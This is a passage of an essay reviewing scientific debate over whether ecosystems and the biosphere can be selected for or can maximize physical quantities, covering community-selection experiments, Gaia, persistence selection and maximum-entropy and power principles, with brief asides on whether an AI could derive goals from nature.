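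The lines bred in opposite directions moved apart, came closer together and then moved apart again. Wilson thought such fluctuations were to be expected of complex systems evolving away from each other. Douglas Stoner, a biologist at the University of South Carolina, asked how long the differences would last. *Artificially selecting microbial communities* (Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and Mitri, 2019) calls the results not entirely conclusive, because the strength of the traits fluctuated and selection didn't work in every repeat. A later paper from the same group, *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* (Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues, 2024), reports that some of Swenson's control lines improved too and that, overall, the communities' performance did not differ significantly from what it had been at the start.

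Later experiments have given mixed results. Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, combined the results of 13 of them, all with control lines in which researchers had chosen the parents at random. On average, the selected communities scored about 28% better than the controls, but the margin of error ran from 7% worse to 76% better. That average depended heavily on one experiment, in which bacteria selected to break down the antifungal drug cycloheximide ended up scoring nine times as high as the controls. Without it, the average improvement falls to about 9%, just short of statistical significance. In a companion study by Swenson's team, pond bacteria selected to break down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline beat the controls by only 0.2%.

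A 2023 experiment, *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities*, repeated the soil design with *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, for eight generations. Selection changed both the microbes and the weight of the plants, most clearly after the fourth and fifth generations. But plant weight also swung widely from one generation to the next, and it swung similarly in sterile soil with no added microbes. Some of the swings that Swenson's team saw may also have come from growing conditions rather than inheritance.

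More elaborate methods do better. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) wanted bacteria that would break down metalworking fluid, an industrial pollutant. They assembled 29 communities of four species each from a pool of 11 species and let them grow for four days. They then separated the ten best communities into their member species and built 29 new communities that resembled those ten. After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollutant, compared with 62% at the start and 63% when the researchers chose the parent communities at random. Most of the species had barely changed, and the improvement came mainly from finding better combinations. Even the best community included a species that contributed nothing, and one pair of species did at least as well as any of the selected communities.

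Success also depends on the goal and the timing. Lee, Shou and Park (2025), in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, found that breeding a community towards a chosen mix of members works only for some starting mixes and some targets. Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019), in *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, succeeded in selecting communities for breaking down chitin, the tough material in insect shells, but had to keep adjusting how long the communities grew between rounds of selection.

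Evolution inside each community also works against the breeder. In *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026) used computer simulations to test the method of separating and rebuilding communities. In 17 of 50 runs, it found the best of 32,767 possible combinations of species. The simulated microbes nevertheless evolved to devote less of their resources to breaking down toxins and more to growth. The communities lost their high performance once the researchers stopped restarting them with equal numbers of each species. Real communities don't always revert so quickly. *Translational microbiomes in agriculture*, a 2026 review, describes bacteria selected in the laboratory for dissolving phosphate that kept this ability when moved to chrysanthemums growing in water.

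Even when selection on a community succeeds, the response may not belong to the community as a whole. Williams and Lenton (2007), in *Artificial selection of simulated microbial ecosystems*, found that interactions between different types of organism contributed to the response in most of their simulations. But when a single species could easily do what the experimenter was selecting for, one species often took over.

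Researchers also disagree about what these experiments imply about nature. *The Epistemic Revolution Induced by Microbiome Studies* (Bapteste, Gérard and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the case made by the ecologist Manuel Blouin, who compares them to Darwin's use of pigeon breeding as evidence for natural selection. If people can breed ecosystems, perhaps nature can too. Lean and colleagues reply that the experimenters supplied the inheritance themselves. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds mate, but the birds pass on their traits without help. Swenson's containers of soil had offspring only because someone mixed a slurry and poured it into new ones. Lean and colleagues therefore regard the experiments as weak evidence that selection changes ecosystems in the wild, though they accept that it can do so in a laboratory.

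Their reply also bears on whether an AI could take its goal from an ecosystem. An engineer or an AI could shape ecosystems towards a target by supplying a population of them, a rule for choosing the winners and a way for the winners to pass on their traits, but the breeder would still have to choose the target. Swenson's team selected for large plants in one line and small plants in another, and nothing about the soil made either the right goal. Selection can also improve the measured score without producing what the breeder wants. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues (2019) warn that a community scored on its total output may win by starting with more cells, even if each cell produces less.

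### Groups of cooperators

Defenders of group selection can accept the plankton calculation and still object that it assumes a single, well-mixed ocean. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues, 2025) defines multilevel selection as what happens when individuals' short-term reproductive interests conflict with longer-term effects on their group's success. Suppose the plankton live in two ponds of 100 cells each, and each pond's gas benefits only the cells in it. The growth rates and the burden of making the gas are the same as before.

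| | Cells before | Producers before | Cells after one generation | Producers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond A | 100 | 90% | 188 | 89.9% |
| Pond B | 100 | 10% | 110 | 9.9% |
| Both ponds | 200 | 50% | 298 | 60.4% |

The share of producers falls within each pond but rises overall, because the pond with more of them grows faster. The benefit no longer cancels out between producers and cheats, because producers are now more likely than cheats to have producers as neighbours.

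If the ponds stay separate, though, the gain is temporary. Cheats keep spreading in pond A, and producers there fall from 90% to 1% in about 676 generations. Producers can keep gaining overall only if groups break up and form again before this happens, or if groups of producers replace groups that cheats have ruined.

The new groups must also differ in their share of producers. If their founders come at random from a common pool, only small groups will differ enough. With the numbers used here, producers gain only when each group starts with fewer than about 50 to 100 cells (the limit depends on how common producers already are), while a litre of seawater can hold millions of cells.

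Yu and colleagues list similar conditions for breeding communities. Selection among groups should work better when the variation between groups is large relative to the variation within them, when few organisms move between groups, and when groups turn over quickly relative to the organisms' generations. In the experiments they combined, selection did work better without mixing and with more communities per line. They didn't have the data to test the effect of turnover.

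Where people have arranged such conditions, cooperation has evolved. Hens in shared cages can be aggressive enough to kill each other. William Muir of Purdue University bred from the best-performing cages instead of the best individual layers. Milius reports that egg laying rose to 160% of the original strain's level and the hens became milder-mannered. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which selection among groups suppressed cheats and favoured lineages that gave up some of their own success for their group's, but the researchers are less sure that natural selection would do the same.

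Selection above the individual may also occur without a breeder. Hermida and Okasha discuss the hypothesis that sexual reproduction persists in animals partly because species that lose it lack the genetic variation to cope with sudden changes and so go extinct. If so, sex has a function for the species, whatever its disadvantages for the individual. But such effects are hard to detect. When Moreno and colleagues tried to find multilevel selection in the family trees of simulated organisms, their method detected mutations that changed fitness by 30% but missed those that changed it by 10%.

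Organisms can benefit from living in a group without the group being a unit of selection. If the plankton from both ponds mix and form new groups at random, no pond is the parent of another. Lean and colleagues point out that in such cases only the organisms have offspring, so success in Lewontin's sense belongs to them and not to the community.

Multilevel selection gives much less support to planetary regulation than to cooperation in a hive or a small pond. A gas that cools the whole Earth benefits every cell on it, including those that don't help make the gas, so all life is in effect one group with no other group to compete against. Hermida and Okasha conclude that the traditional critique of Gaia "was basically correct". Doolittle, who first made that critique, now thinks that lasting longer might count as success even for something that never reproduces.

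## The case that selection by survival could shape a biosphere

Selection by survival can lower the average risk of collapse among biospheres even if none of them reproduces or becomes safer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 planets with life, half the biospheres have a 10% risk of collapsing in each ten-million-year period, and the other half have a 1% risk. After 20 periods, about 61 of the fragile biospheres (500 × 0.9²⁰) and 409 of the stable ones (500 × 0.99²⁰) remain. Stable biospheres now make up 87% of the total, up from half, and the average risk among the survivors has fallen from 5.5% to about 2.2%.

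Persistence selection sorts things that don't reproduce by how long they last. Doolittle proposed in 2014 that it is a form of natural selection and could reconcile Gaia with Darwin. He would amend two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, counting lasting longer as success alongside leaving more offspring, and counting a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as inheritance.

Sorting alone doesn't achieve much. Arthur takes an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the quartz grains survive to form beaches. Weathering didn't make the quartz, but only removed everything else. Boyle explains that some philosophers find this uninteresting because, if nothing reproduces and mutates, no new variants appear and the variety can only shrink. Among the 1,000 planets, no biosphere can end up with a risk below 1%, because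 none started below 1%.

Doolittle answers that biospheres, unlike grains of quartz, keep changing while they last. Organisms evolve by ordinary selection, and some of their new traits happen to make the whole biosphere more or less likely to survive. A biosphere that lasts longer has more time to acquire another helpful trait, so the oldest survivors should have accumulated several.

Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative Mechanisms for Gaia*, tested this idea on 10,000 simulated biospheres. Each contained microbes that consumed and excreted nutrients and, as a side effect, warmed or cooled their world. Temperature affected only the whole biosphere's risk of sudden extinction, not the microbes' growth. That risk rose with the distance from an ideal temperature. The researchers compared these biospheres with another 10,000 that had a constant extinction risk.

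When the worlds started far from the ideal temperature, the changing biospheres at first died out about as fast as the unchanging ones. Later they did better, and a significant number far outlived the last of the unchanging ones. But when the worlds started close to the ideal, the changing biospheres did worse. The microbes changed the temperature at random, so many of the changes helped when it was far from the ideal, but most did harm when it was close. Persistence selection removed the worst failures in both cases, but it gave life no tendency to move the temperature towards the ideal.

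### Looking for a population

The Earth has only one biosphere, so Doolittle has looked for other entities that could form a population of competitors. One candidate is the clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. Every known organism belongs to a single clade descended from the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. LUCA was already a sophisticated cell with most of the machinery for making proteins, so Doolittle reasons that it must have had rivals whose descendants all died out. A clade can't reproduce and can only persist or go extinct, so the problem of "too many parents" doesn't arise.

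Doolittle suspects that LUCA's clade had advantages as a group. Its members share a biochemistry, so most are edible to some other organism. They also share a genetic code, so microbes can pick up useful genes from unrelated species (lateral gene transfer).

He uses a chemostat, a vessel in which biologists keep microbes growing at a constant density, to illustrate how a clade could benefit from a trait that harms most of its members. If a mutation makes a cell's descendants vary in the temperature at which they grow best, most of them grow worse than ordinary cells at a steady temperature, and selection removes them. If the temperature fluctuates, the varied family is more likely to include some members that survive, so variability spreads even though it handicaps the average cell.

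Hermida and Okasha accept selection among clades in principle but object to the timing. Any rivals to LUCA's clade must have gone extinct very early, whereas most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain, such as an oxygen-rich atmosphere, appeared much later and so can't have helped LUCA's descendants outcompete those rivals. Doolittle replies that selection among clades never ended, since the branches of the tree of life are always competing to be the ancestor of everything that lives later. Hermida and Okasha see little reason to expect any one branch to replace all the others, and they point out that the biosphere would lose much of its diversity and become less resilient if one did.

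Doolittle has also proposed treating the planet's nutrient cycles, instead of the organisms that run them, as the units of selection. His slogan is "it's the song, not the singer", because a song can outlive everyone who first sang it. In the nitrogen cycle, for example, some microbes turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonium, others turn ammonium into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. According to Arthur, the modern version of this cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species performing each step have changed significantly.

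A cycle lasts through what Doolittle calls recruitment. Each step produces a substance that some other microbe can live on, so if the species performing the next step dies out, its food remains and another species can evolve or move in to use it. The cycle therefore affects which genes become common. A cycle can also exist in more than one version, so cycles might form a small population of competitors, unlike the biosphere as a whole, which has no competitors.

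The difficulty is telling where one nutrient cycle stops and another starts, since they share steps and feed into each other. Hermida and Okasha note that it is hard to tell whether two cycles compete or cooperate. They add that Gaia requires all the cycles to work together as a single unit, and that only one such unit exists.

### A contest between two nutrient cycles

In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to tell cycles apart. Under their proposal, a recycling route counts as a separate competitor only if it has its own lasting effect on the planet and that effect changes how long the route survives. They then built a model in which routes could meet both conditions.

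The model contains an essential nutrient that exists in three chemical forms, and four species, A, B, C and D, that each convert one form into another. Only some individuals in each species carry out its conversion. The nutrient can cycle by a short route through A and B, or by a longer one through C, D and B. Both routes pass through B, so nobody could separate them by looking at the nutrient alone.

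As a side effect of the short route, waste products from A and B also react together and gradually use up a store of material in the model's climate system, much as slight warming might deplete a frozen deposit of greenhouse gas. When the store runs out, the climate shifts abruptly to a new state that suppresses species C. The long route then fails, and the short one takes over.

Boyle and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Where the side effect was strong, the short route generally displaced the long one. Selection within each species never favoured A's or B's active individuals over C's or D's, so ordinary competition between organisms doesn't explain the result. The result also depended on timing. In two otherwise identical runs, the short route displaced the long one when the climate system changed ten times more slowly than the organisms, but not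 when it changed 20 times more slowly.

Boyle and colleagues think that something similar followed the Great Oxidation, when oxygen built up in the air about 2.3 billion years ago. Together, microbes that made oxygen and microbes that used it made most of the planet's surface uninhabitable for older forms of life that lived without it. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which had evolved for unrelated reasons, and separate climate feedbacks then probably helped to keep the oxygen level high.

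The model shows that such a contest is possible, but its designers chose which species the new climate would harm. If the abrupt shift had suppressed A instead of C, the short route would have destroyed itself. Boyle and colleagues used a second model to estimate the probability of the whole sequence of events at roughly one in 20. They expect this kind of selection to matter only in rare, major upheavals, and they say it can't build complex adaptations step by step as ordinary evolution does.

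The winning route also didn't improve conditions for all life. The average amount of the nutrient fell after the long route collapsed, which Boyle and colleagues call a form of "tragedy of the commons", and recycling was greatest in simulations where the two routes couldn't interfere with each other. Writing alone, Boyle says that a cycle that displaces its competitor secures conditions that suit the surviving metabolisms, with no clear connection to habitability for life as a whole. Humans may see the Great Oxidation as a success because, like other oxygen-breathing organisms, they descend from the side that won.

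### Collapse and try again

Timothy Lenton and his colleagues have taken another approach, which needs only one planet. It goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British cybernetics researcher who built a machine called the homeostat in the late 1940s. The machine had to keep four variables within set limits. Whenever they strayed outside, it rewired its connections at random until it found an arrangement that kept them steady.

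In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues apply this principle to the Earth and call it sequential selection. A single system passes through a series of states, and stable states last longer than unstable ones. The process starts when organisms evolve a new trait that alters their surroundings. If the change helps life grow, life expands until its own effects limit it, and the system settles. If the change is harmful and nothing checks it in time, the planet approaches the limits of habitability. For example, it might freeze over almost completely, leaving life in a few warm refuges. This ends the old arrangement of life and climate, and the survivors start a new one.

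Several simulations behave like this. In one called Greenhouse World, which Lenton and colleagues describe, organisms change the temperature of a shared atmosphere and new species arrive at random. Unstable communities lose species until a simpler, stable group remains, then a new species disrupts that group and the process repeats. These worlds typically stabilize 10 to 30 times before an invader sets off a runaway change that kills everything.

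Lenton and colleagues describe sequential selection as "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning that it stops at the first arrangement that is good enough. Natural selection can refine an eye over many generations because offspring inherit each small improvement. In sequential selection, a reset breaks up the old arrangement, and Hermida and Okasha note that nothing guarantees the next stable state will be more favourable to life than the last.

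Boyle raises the more basic question of why none of the resets killed everything. Each reset risks ending all life unless physical limits rule that out, in which case there is nothing for Gaia to explain. If life has a 90% chance of surviving each reset, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten and a 4% chance of surviving thirty. Sequential selection can explain why a surviving planet spends most of its time in stable states, but it assumes that life survives the resets.

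### A ratchet

A process can appear to improve something without doing so. Arthur and Nicholson (2024) show this with a game in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*. A player rolls a ten-sided die, waits for as many steps as the number rolled, and then rolls again. The die represents a planet, and each roll represents a state of its biosphere that lasts for that many steps. The average roll is always 5.5, but someone who looks at the die at random moments will see an average of 7, because a ten stays on view ten times as long as a one. By the same reasoning, anyone who looks at a planet at a random time will probably find it in one of its stable periods.

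Arthur and Nicholson then add memory to the game. The die starts with a single face and gains another whenever it shows its highest number. Now the rolls do improve, but slowly, because higher numbers mean longer waits between rolls. According to their formula, a player should expect to see about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 120 after a million.

For a planet, the extra faces would be species that survive a collapse. A disaster may kill most individuals and still leave many species alive in small numbers. In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2022) suggest three ways the Earth preserves this variety. Microbes can lie dormant for very long periods, and researchers have reported reviving some from amber millions of years old. Plants and animals retreat to refuges where the climate is milder. Useful genes can also pass between microbes and so outlive the species in which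 they arose. Each recovery could then draw on a more diverse pool than the one before, which would turn sequential selection into a ratchet.

They tested this in a simulation called the Tangled Nature Model. Each organism has a genome of 20 binary digits, which determines its species. Random numbers set how much each species directly helps or harms the others (three quarters of the possible effects are zero) and how much it improves or degrades their shared environment. Harmful effects are as likely as helpful ones. Organisms reproduce faster when their neighbours help them and more slowly when the world is crowded, and they die at random.

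With mutation switched off, sparse ecosystems were more likely to die out by chance, so the average population of the survivors rose. This is persistence selection, and Arthur and Nicholson consider the improvement close to a tautology, since the ecosystems that survive are the ones with whatever survival requires. Next, they replaced each extinct ecosystem with a new random set of species. Most weak ecosystems failed within a few thousand generations, and replacements became rarer as chance produced ecosystems that lasted. This process, called sequential selection, also involves no learning from one attempt to the next.

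But when they switched mutation on and began each of 1,000 runs with a single species, the average population and the number of species rose over time, and upheavals became less frequent. Most runs survived to the end. The gains grew with the logarithm of time, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 generations added about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

At any moment, the core of such an ecosystem is a few abundant species that help each other, surrounded by many rare species. A mutant can spread only if the existing species help it enough to overcome the crowding, so larger populations are harder to invade. A mutant that succeeds often ruins the core it depends on. A new core then forms from whichever remaining species grow fastest together. Larger populations support more rare species, so the next core has more candidates and is more likely to be a good one.

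This is the best evidence that a single ecosystem can improve without competing against others. Arthur and Nicholson also measured habitability, or how much the species' combined effects on the environment raise the number of organisms the world can support. These effects were consistently positive but, less encouragingly, didn't seem to grow over time. The population grew mainly because species helped each other directly.

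Boyle objects that the ratchet depends on diversity producing stability, a link ecologists have long disputed. Hermida and Okasha also doubt that the connection is so simple. In the Tangled Nature Model, diversity produces stability through crowding, which keeps most newcomers out. But on Earth, a larger pool of species contains more potential disruptors, such as the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, as well as more potential partners.

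### One planet, one flip of the coin

Hermida and Okasha give the most careful reply to all these proposals, partly because they accept so much of them. They agree that selection doesn't need reproduction or direct competition, that a by-product of selection among organisms can acquire a function for a larger whole, and that selection among wholes can preserve a trait it didn't create. In a population of 1,000 biospheres, then, persistence selection would be real natural selection, and the survivors' stabilizing traits could be real adaptations.

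Doolittle argues that if long-lasting biospheres tend to have traits that help them last, the same should be true of a biosphere that was always alone. Hermida and Okasha don't extend the argument to a population of one, because they think such traits count as adaptations only if selection made them more common in a population. A lone biosphere has no population in which a trait could become more common, so the trait may still be helpful, but selection hasn't favoured it.

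They also argue that nobody could tell selection from luck. Suppose a coin is slightly weighted towards heads, and someone flips it once and gets heads. That single flip can't show whether the result came from the weighting or from chance. Similarly, if a biosphere acquires a stabilizing trait and then survives for a billion years, it may have survived because of the trait, or it might have survived anyway. With many biospheres, researchers could compare those that had the trait with those that didn't.

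In the example of the 1,000 planets, a survivor picked at random after 20 periods has an 87% chance of being stable, but only because half the planets were stable to begin with. If just one in 1,000 had been stable, about 121 fragile biospheres would remain, probably along with the stable one, and a survivor picked at random would have less than a 1% chance of being stable. The inhabitants of a single old planet don't know the starting mix, so they can't tell from its age alone whether it is stable or is a fragile planet that happened to survive. They also couldn't have found themselves on a planet where life had died out, and this bias affects how anyone reads the geological record.

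Their last argument is that sequential selection provides a different kind of explanation from Darwin's. They borrow an example from Sober about a school class in which every child is good at music. The children may have had years of lessons, which would explain how each of them became musical. Or the school may have admitted only children who passed a music exam, which would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Darwin's explanations are like the exam because they account for the make-up of a population. This can be true even of a population with one member left, such as the last dodo, since selection explains why the remaining dodo is a flightless bird and not a different bird that could fly. Sequential selection is like the lessons because it describes how one biosphere changed, and there was never a different biosphere that might have taken its place.

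If there were a population of inhabited planets across the universe, real selection would act among them. That would explain why long-lasting biospheres had become common, but Lovelock and Margulis wanted to know why the Earth in particular had stayed habitable.

Some of Gaia's defenders think this dispute is largely about a word. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) argue in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that a theory of Gaia needn't follow from natural selection and only has to be consistent with it, as it does with thermodynamics. Hermida and Okasha largely agree, since they say that sequential selection may be a valuable scientific idea even if it isn't Darwinian. But the word matters to anyone who hopes to find a goal in nature, because if no selection has acted on the biosphere as a whole, a stable climate has no function in the sense that shivering does, and is more like the steady level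 of a lake.

Arthur goes further and denies that adaptation needs a population at all. Imagine a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that opens only on a certain phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the job takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and it never reproduces. Arthur concludes that a single thing can build up a complex adaptation if it meets three conditions:

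- Its features vary at random.
- Some of its states last longer than others.
- It doesn't change so fast that it loses its gains before it can build on them.

Arthur uses the same arithmetic to argue against luck as an explanation. The Milky Way has about a trillion stars, most of them probably with planets, but a trillion random spins, one for each star, would be enough to find a phrase of only about eight letters. If the Earth's system of regulation is as intricate as the 23-letter phrase, chance is a poor explanation for it.

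This is a good answer to the claim that a single biosphere can't accumulate improvements. It is a weaker answer to the coin problem, because it assumes that planetary regulation is hard to find, and some of it may be easy. Silicate rock removes carbon dioxide faster in warm weather on any planet with rain, and Daisyworld needs only two kinds of plant. The lock also opens quickly only because each correct letter stays in place as soon as it appears. A planet works like that only if each partial improvement makes the planet's current state last longer even without the others. Arthur has shown that a planet could accumulate stabilizing traits this way, but whether the Earth did is an open question.

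### Lasting is not flourishing

If the defenders are right that the Earth's biosphere has its features because they helped it last, it would have something close to a goal, but a very undemanding one. Arthur writes that selection for persistence "is not equivalent to optimizing reproduction or biomass", and illustrates this with a Daisyworld that has only black daisies. The daisies warm the planet until the heat stops them from spreading. The planet then stays at that temperature, even though it would have more flowers if it were cooler.

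The same thing happened in some of the biospheres that Nicholson and colleagues simulated. In a further set of runs, they let temperature affect the microbes' growth as well as the risk of extinction. This feedback stopped the temperature from drifting without limit, which helped many biospheres survive. But in some runs it held the temperature close to the edge of what the microbes could tolerate. When the temperature improved, the microbes multiplied and pushed it back towards the edge, and when it worsened, enough of them died to weaken their effect on it. One of these biospheres stayed steady with fewer microbes than it had supported earlier and fewer than its nutrients could have fed.

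Lenton and colleagues accept that most Earth-like rocky planets might settle into states very different from Earth's present one, and that the simplest form of sequential selection doesn't favour any particular kind of biosphere. A planet with only microbes under thick ice would meet the standard of persistence as well as one with forests and whales, if it lasted as long. An AI with only that standard would have no reason to prefer the planet with forests.

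## The case that ecosystems maximize or minimize a physical quantity

An ecosystem could optimize something without having been selected to do so, just as a ball in a bowl minimizes its height. Since the 1920s, scientists have proposed several quantities, most of them from physics, that ecosystems might maximize or minimize. Any stable system minimizes some function, so these proposals are informative only if scientists name the quantity in advance and the same quantity applies to forests, lakes and ponds.

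### Power

In 1922 Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection maximizes the flow of energy through living systems. As Bettencourt explains in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, every organism has to harvest energy, so those that harvest more than their rivals can sustain larger numbers of their kind. Lotka extended this reasoning to whole ecosystems and concluded that selection "tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum", as far as the system's constraints allow (quoted in Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*).

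Even if organisms optimize something, it doesn't follow that ecosystems do. Cheating plankton can spread while the whole population's growth slows, and a tall tree gets much of its light by taking it from its neighbours.

The American ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton refined the idea in 1955 by asking how fast a system can do useful work. Hall and McWhirter, who defend the principle, illustrate this with a rope over a pulley, where falling rocks on one side lift coal on the other. A very light load of coal shoots up, but there is little of it. A load almost as heavy as the rocks barely moves. Let the load be a fraction *x* of the rocks' weight, and suppose it rises at a speed proportional to the difference between the two weights. The useful power is then proportional to

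x(1 − x)

which is greatest when *x* is ½. Half the rocks' energy lifts coal and the other half turns into heat. Odum and Pinkerton therefore expected systems that survive competition to run at about half of their ideal efficiency.

The maximum power principle predicts that in a logged forest, plants that capture energy faster will replace slower ones until the vegetation captures as much useful energy as the site allows. Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo looked for such a maximum in the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico, taking measurements up to the treetops. They found that net photosynthesis, the energy left after the plants' own respiration, peaked at around 800 metres. Lower down, heat increased respiration, and higher up, clouds reduced photosynthesis.

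Hall and McWhirter count this as evidence for the principle, but it is weak. The survey compared forests in different climates, whereas the principle concerns which of several possible forests will occupy one site. Every stand in Luquillo could be far below the maximum possible at its site, and the most productive could still be at 800 metres. Net photosynthesis is also an awkward measure of success for a mature forest. Ghedini, Loreau and Marshall (2020) note in *Community efficiency during succession* that the early stages of regrowth may produce biomass fastest.

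Hall and McWhirter acknowledge the criticism that Odum "never really tested" the principle. The principle is also hard to refute because it refers to constraints. Lotka thought that fast users of energy would win where energy is abundant and economical ones where it is scarce, so either result can fit the principle unless someone specifies the constraints beforehand.

### Entropy production

Entropy measures how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work. A system at temperature *T* that turns useful energy into heat at a rate *P* produces entropy at the rate *P/T*. According to the principle of maximum entropy production, a system whose flows can be arranged in many ways will settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest.

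The principle's best-known success concerns the climate. Air and sea carry heat from the tropics to the poles, and a heat flow *Q* between them produces entropy at the rate

Q(1/T_poles − 1/T_tropics)

This is zero if no heat flows, and also if so much flows that the temperatures become equal, so the maximum is in between. The Australian scientist Garth Paltridge calculated the temperatures that would give this maximum. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) reports that his results roughly matched the real temperatures, and that other researchers have made similar calculations for Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. The German Earth scientist Axel Kleidon has applied the principle to the whole Earth, life included.

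A physical law would be more convincing if it followed from established physics, and in 2003 and 2005 Roderick Dewar published what he presented as derivations. He used the physicist Edwin Jaynes's method of inference. If someone knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5, Jaynes's method assigns the six faces the most even probabilities that give that average, to avoid assuming anything else. Dewar applied this method to the paths that a system might take through time.

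The derivations have not settled the matter. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, found that near equilibrium the 2003 derivation leads to *minimum* entropy production. The main derivation in the 2005 paper works only near equilibrium, and another in that paper's appendix leaves some points unresolved. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that both papers have a fundamental problem in their starting analysis. But *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) argues that the principle describes reproducible behaviour and so must be derivable from Jaynes's method. *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System* (2009) offers a derivation of only a local, conditional form of the principle.

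Herrmann-Pillath (2011), in *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis*, is sympathetic to Kleidon but points out that Jaynes's method alone can't show that any physical quantity is at a maximum. The method is a way of making good guesses from limited knowledge. The ecologist John Harte has used it to predict how species, body sizes and wildfires are distributed, and *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy* notes that he succeeded without assuming any ecological mechanism. His success therefore doesn't show that ecosystems tend to maximize anything.

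Han and colleagues still describe the principle as heavily debated and not generally accepted, although their own experiments support a version of it. They blame this partly on researchers who don't specify which entropy they mean. For example, a device connected to a 100-volt supply with an internal resistance of 100 ohms gives off the most heat, 25 watts, when its own resistance is also 100 ohms. The whole circuit then gives off 50 watts. If the device's resistance falls to 1 ohm, the whole circuit gives off 99 watts but the device only about 1. A device that maximized its own entropy production would therefore end up in a different state from one that maximized the total. The same ambiguity arises for a lake, because the calculation may or may not include its surroundings.

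*Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production* (Meysman and Bruers, 2010) tested the idea on standard food-web models of deep-sea mud, in which bacteria feed on dead matter sinking from above. In every model, the mud produced more entropy with life in it than without. When bacteria were the only organisms, the stable state was also the one that produced the most entropy.

Adding a predator broke the second pattern. Predators keep the bacteria scarce, so more of the dead matter goes unused. By the model's figures for the richest food supply, this cuts the rate at which organisms in the mud burn food, and therefore entropy production, by about 6%. A state without predators would produce more entropy, but it isn't stable because a few arriving predators would multiply.

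An omnivore that eats both the bacteria and the dead matter was a bigger problem for the principle. It lives poorly on dead matter, needing five times the concentration that the bacteria need. But where food is plentiful, it can eat the bacteria to extinction and then leave more of the dead matter unused. Over part of the range, entropy production fell as the food supply rose. These results come from models rather than measurements, but real ecosystems also have predators and omnivores. If the principle fails for three-part food webs, we shouldn't assume it holds for a forest.

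### Stored energy and organized flows

The Danish ecologist Sven Erik Jørgensen thought that ecosystems maximize the useful energy they store, instead of the rate at which they use it. Exergy is the work that a system could do while coming to equilibrium with its surroundings. A dry log has a lot of it and the ash left after burning has almost none. Jørgensen's version, eco-exergy, adds up the organisms in a place and gives each kind a weight:

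eco-exergy = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + β₃c₃ + …

where each *c* is the concentration of one kind of organism and β is its weight. Dead organic matter has a weight of 1, and organisms with more genetic information have higher weights. In a recovering forest, eco-exergy should rise as wood accumulates and large animals return.

*Thermodynamics in Ecology* (Nielsen, Müller and colleagues, 2020), a review that Jørgensen co-wrote, reports that exergy rises as ecosystems develop. Most of its evidence comes from lakes and other waters. But biomass usually builds up after a disturbance anyway, and a quantity can rise for years without reaching its maximum. Nielsen and colleagues also concede that researchers can calculate these values but not measure them. Meysman and Bruers say that no theoretical way exists to work out the chemical potential of living tissue, which such calculations need.

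The American ecologist Robert Ulanowicz proposed ascendency, a quantity that describes the network of flows between organisms. It equals the total flow multiplied by a measure of how organized the flow is, meaning how much one learns about where a unit of food is going by knowing where it came from.

Suppose two herbivores eat a total of 100 units a day from two plants. If each herbivore takes 25 units from each plant, an observer who knows which plant was eaten learns nothing about which herbivore ate it, so the organization and the ascendency are both zero. If each herbivore instead eats 50 units of a different plant, the observer can tell from the plant which herbivore ate it. The organization is then one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the ascendency is 100. Doubling the flows would double the ascendency.

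Ulanowicz expected ascendency to increase in undisturbed ecosystems. A recovering forest would first gain flow and later gain organization as specialists arrive. This prediction is hard to test, because ecologists have to estimate every significant flow in the network and repeat the work as the forest ages. Ulanowicz also came to think that very high organization makes an ecosystem brittle. In the example, losing one plant would starve one of the specialists, while both generalists would still have something to eat. If he was right, maximum ascendency isn't a good state for an ecosystem.

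### The species that leaves the least

The best-supported result is more modest and concerns competition between species. The ecologist David Tilman proposed that when several species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can survive on the least of it wins. That minimum level, at which a species' growth just balances its deaths, is called its *R\** (pronounced "R star").

In the usual model, a species grows at the rate

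μR/(K + R)

where *R* is the amount of nutrient available, μ is the species' maximum growth rate and *K* is the nutrient level at which it grows at half that rate. If it dies at the rate *m*, growth balances death when

R\* = K × m / (μ − m)

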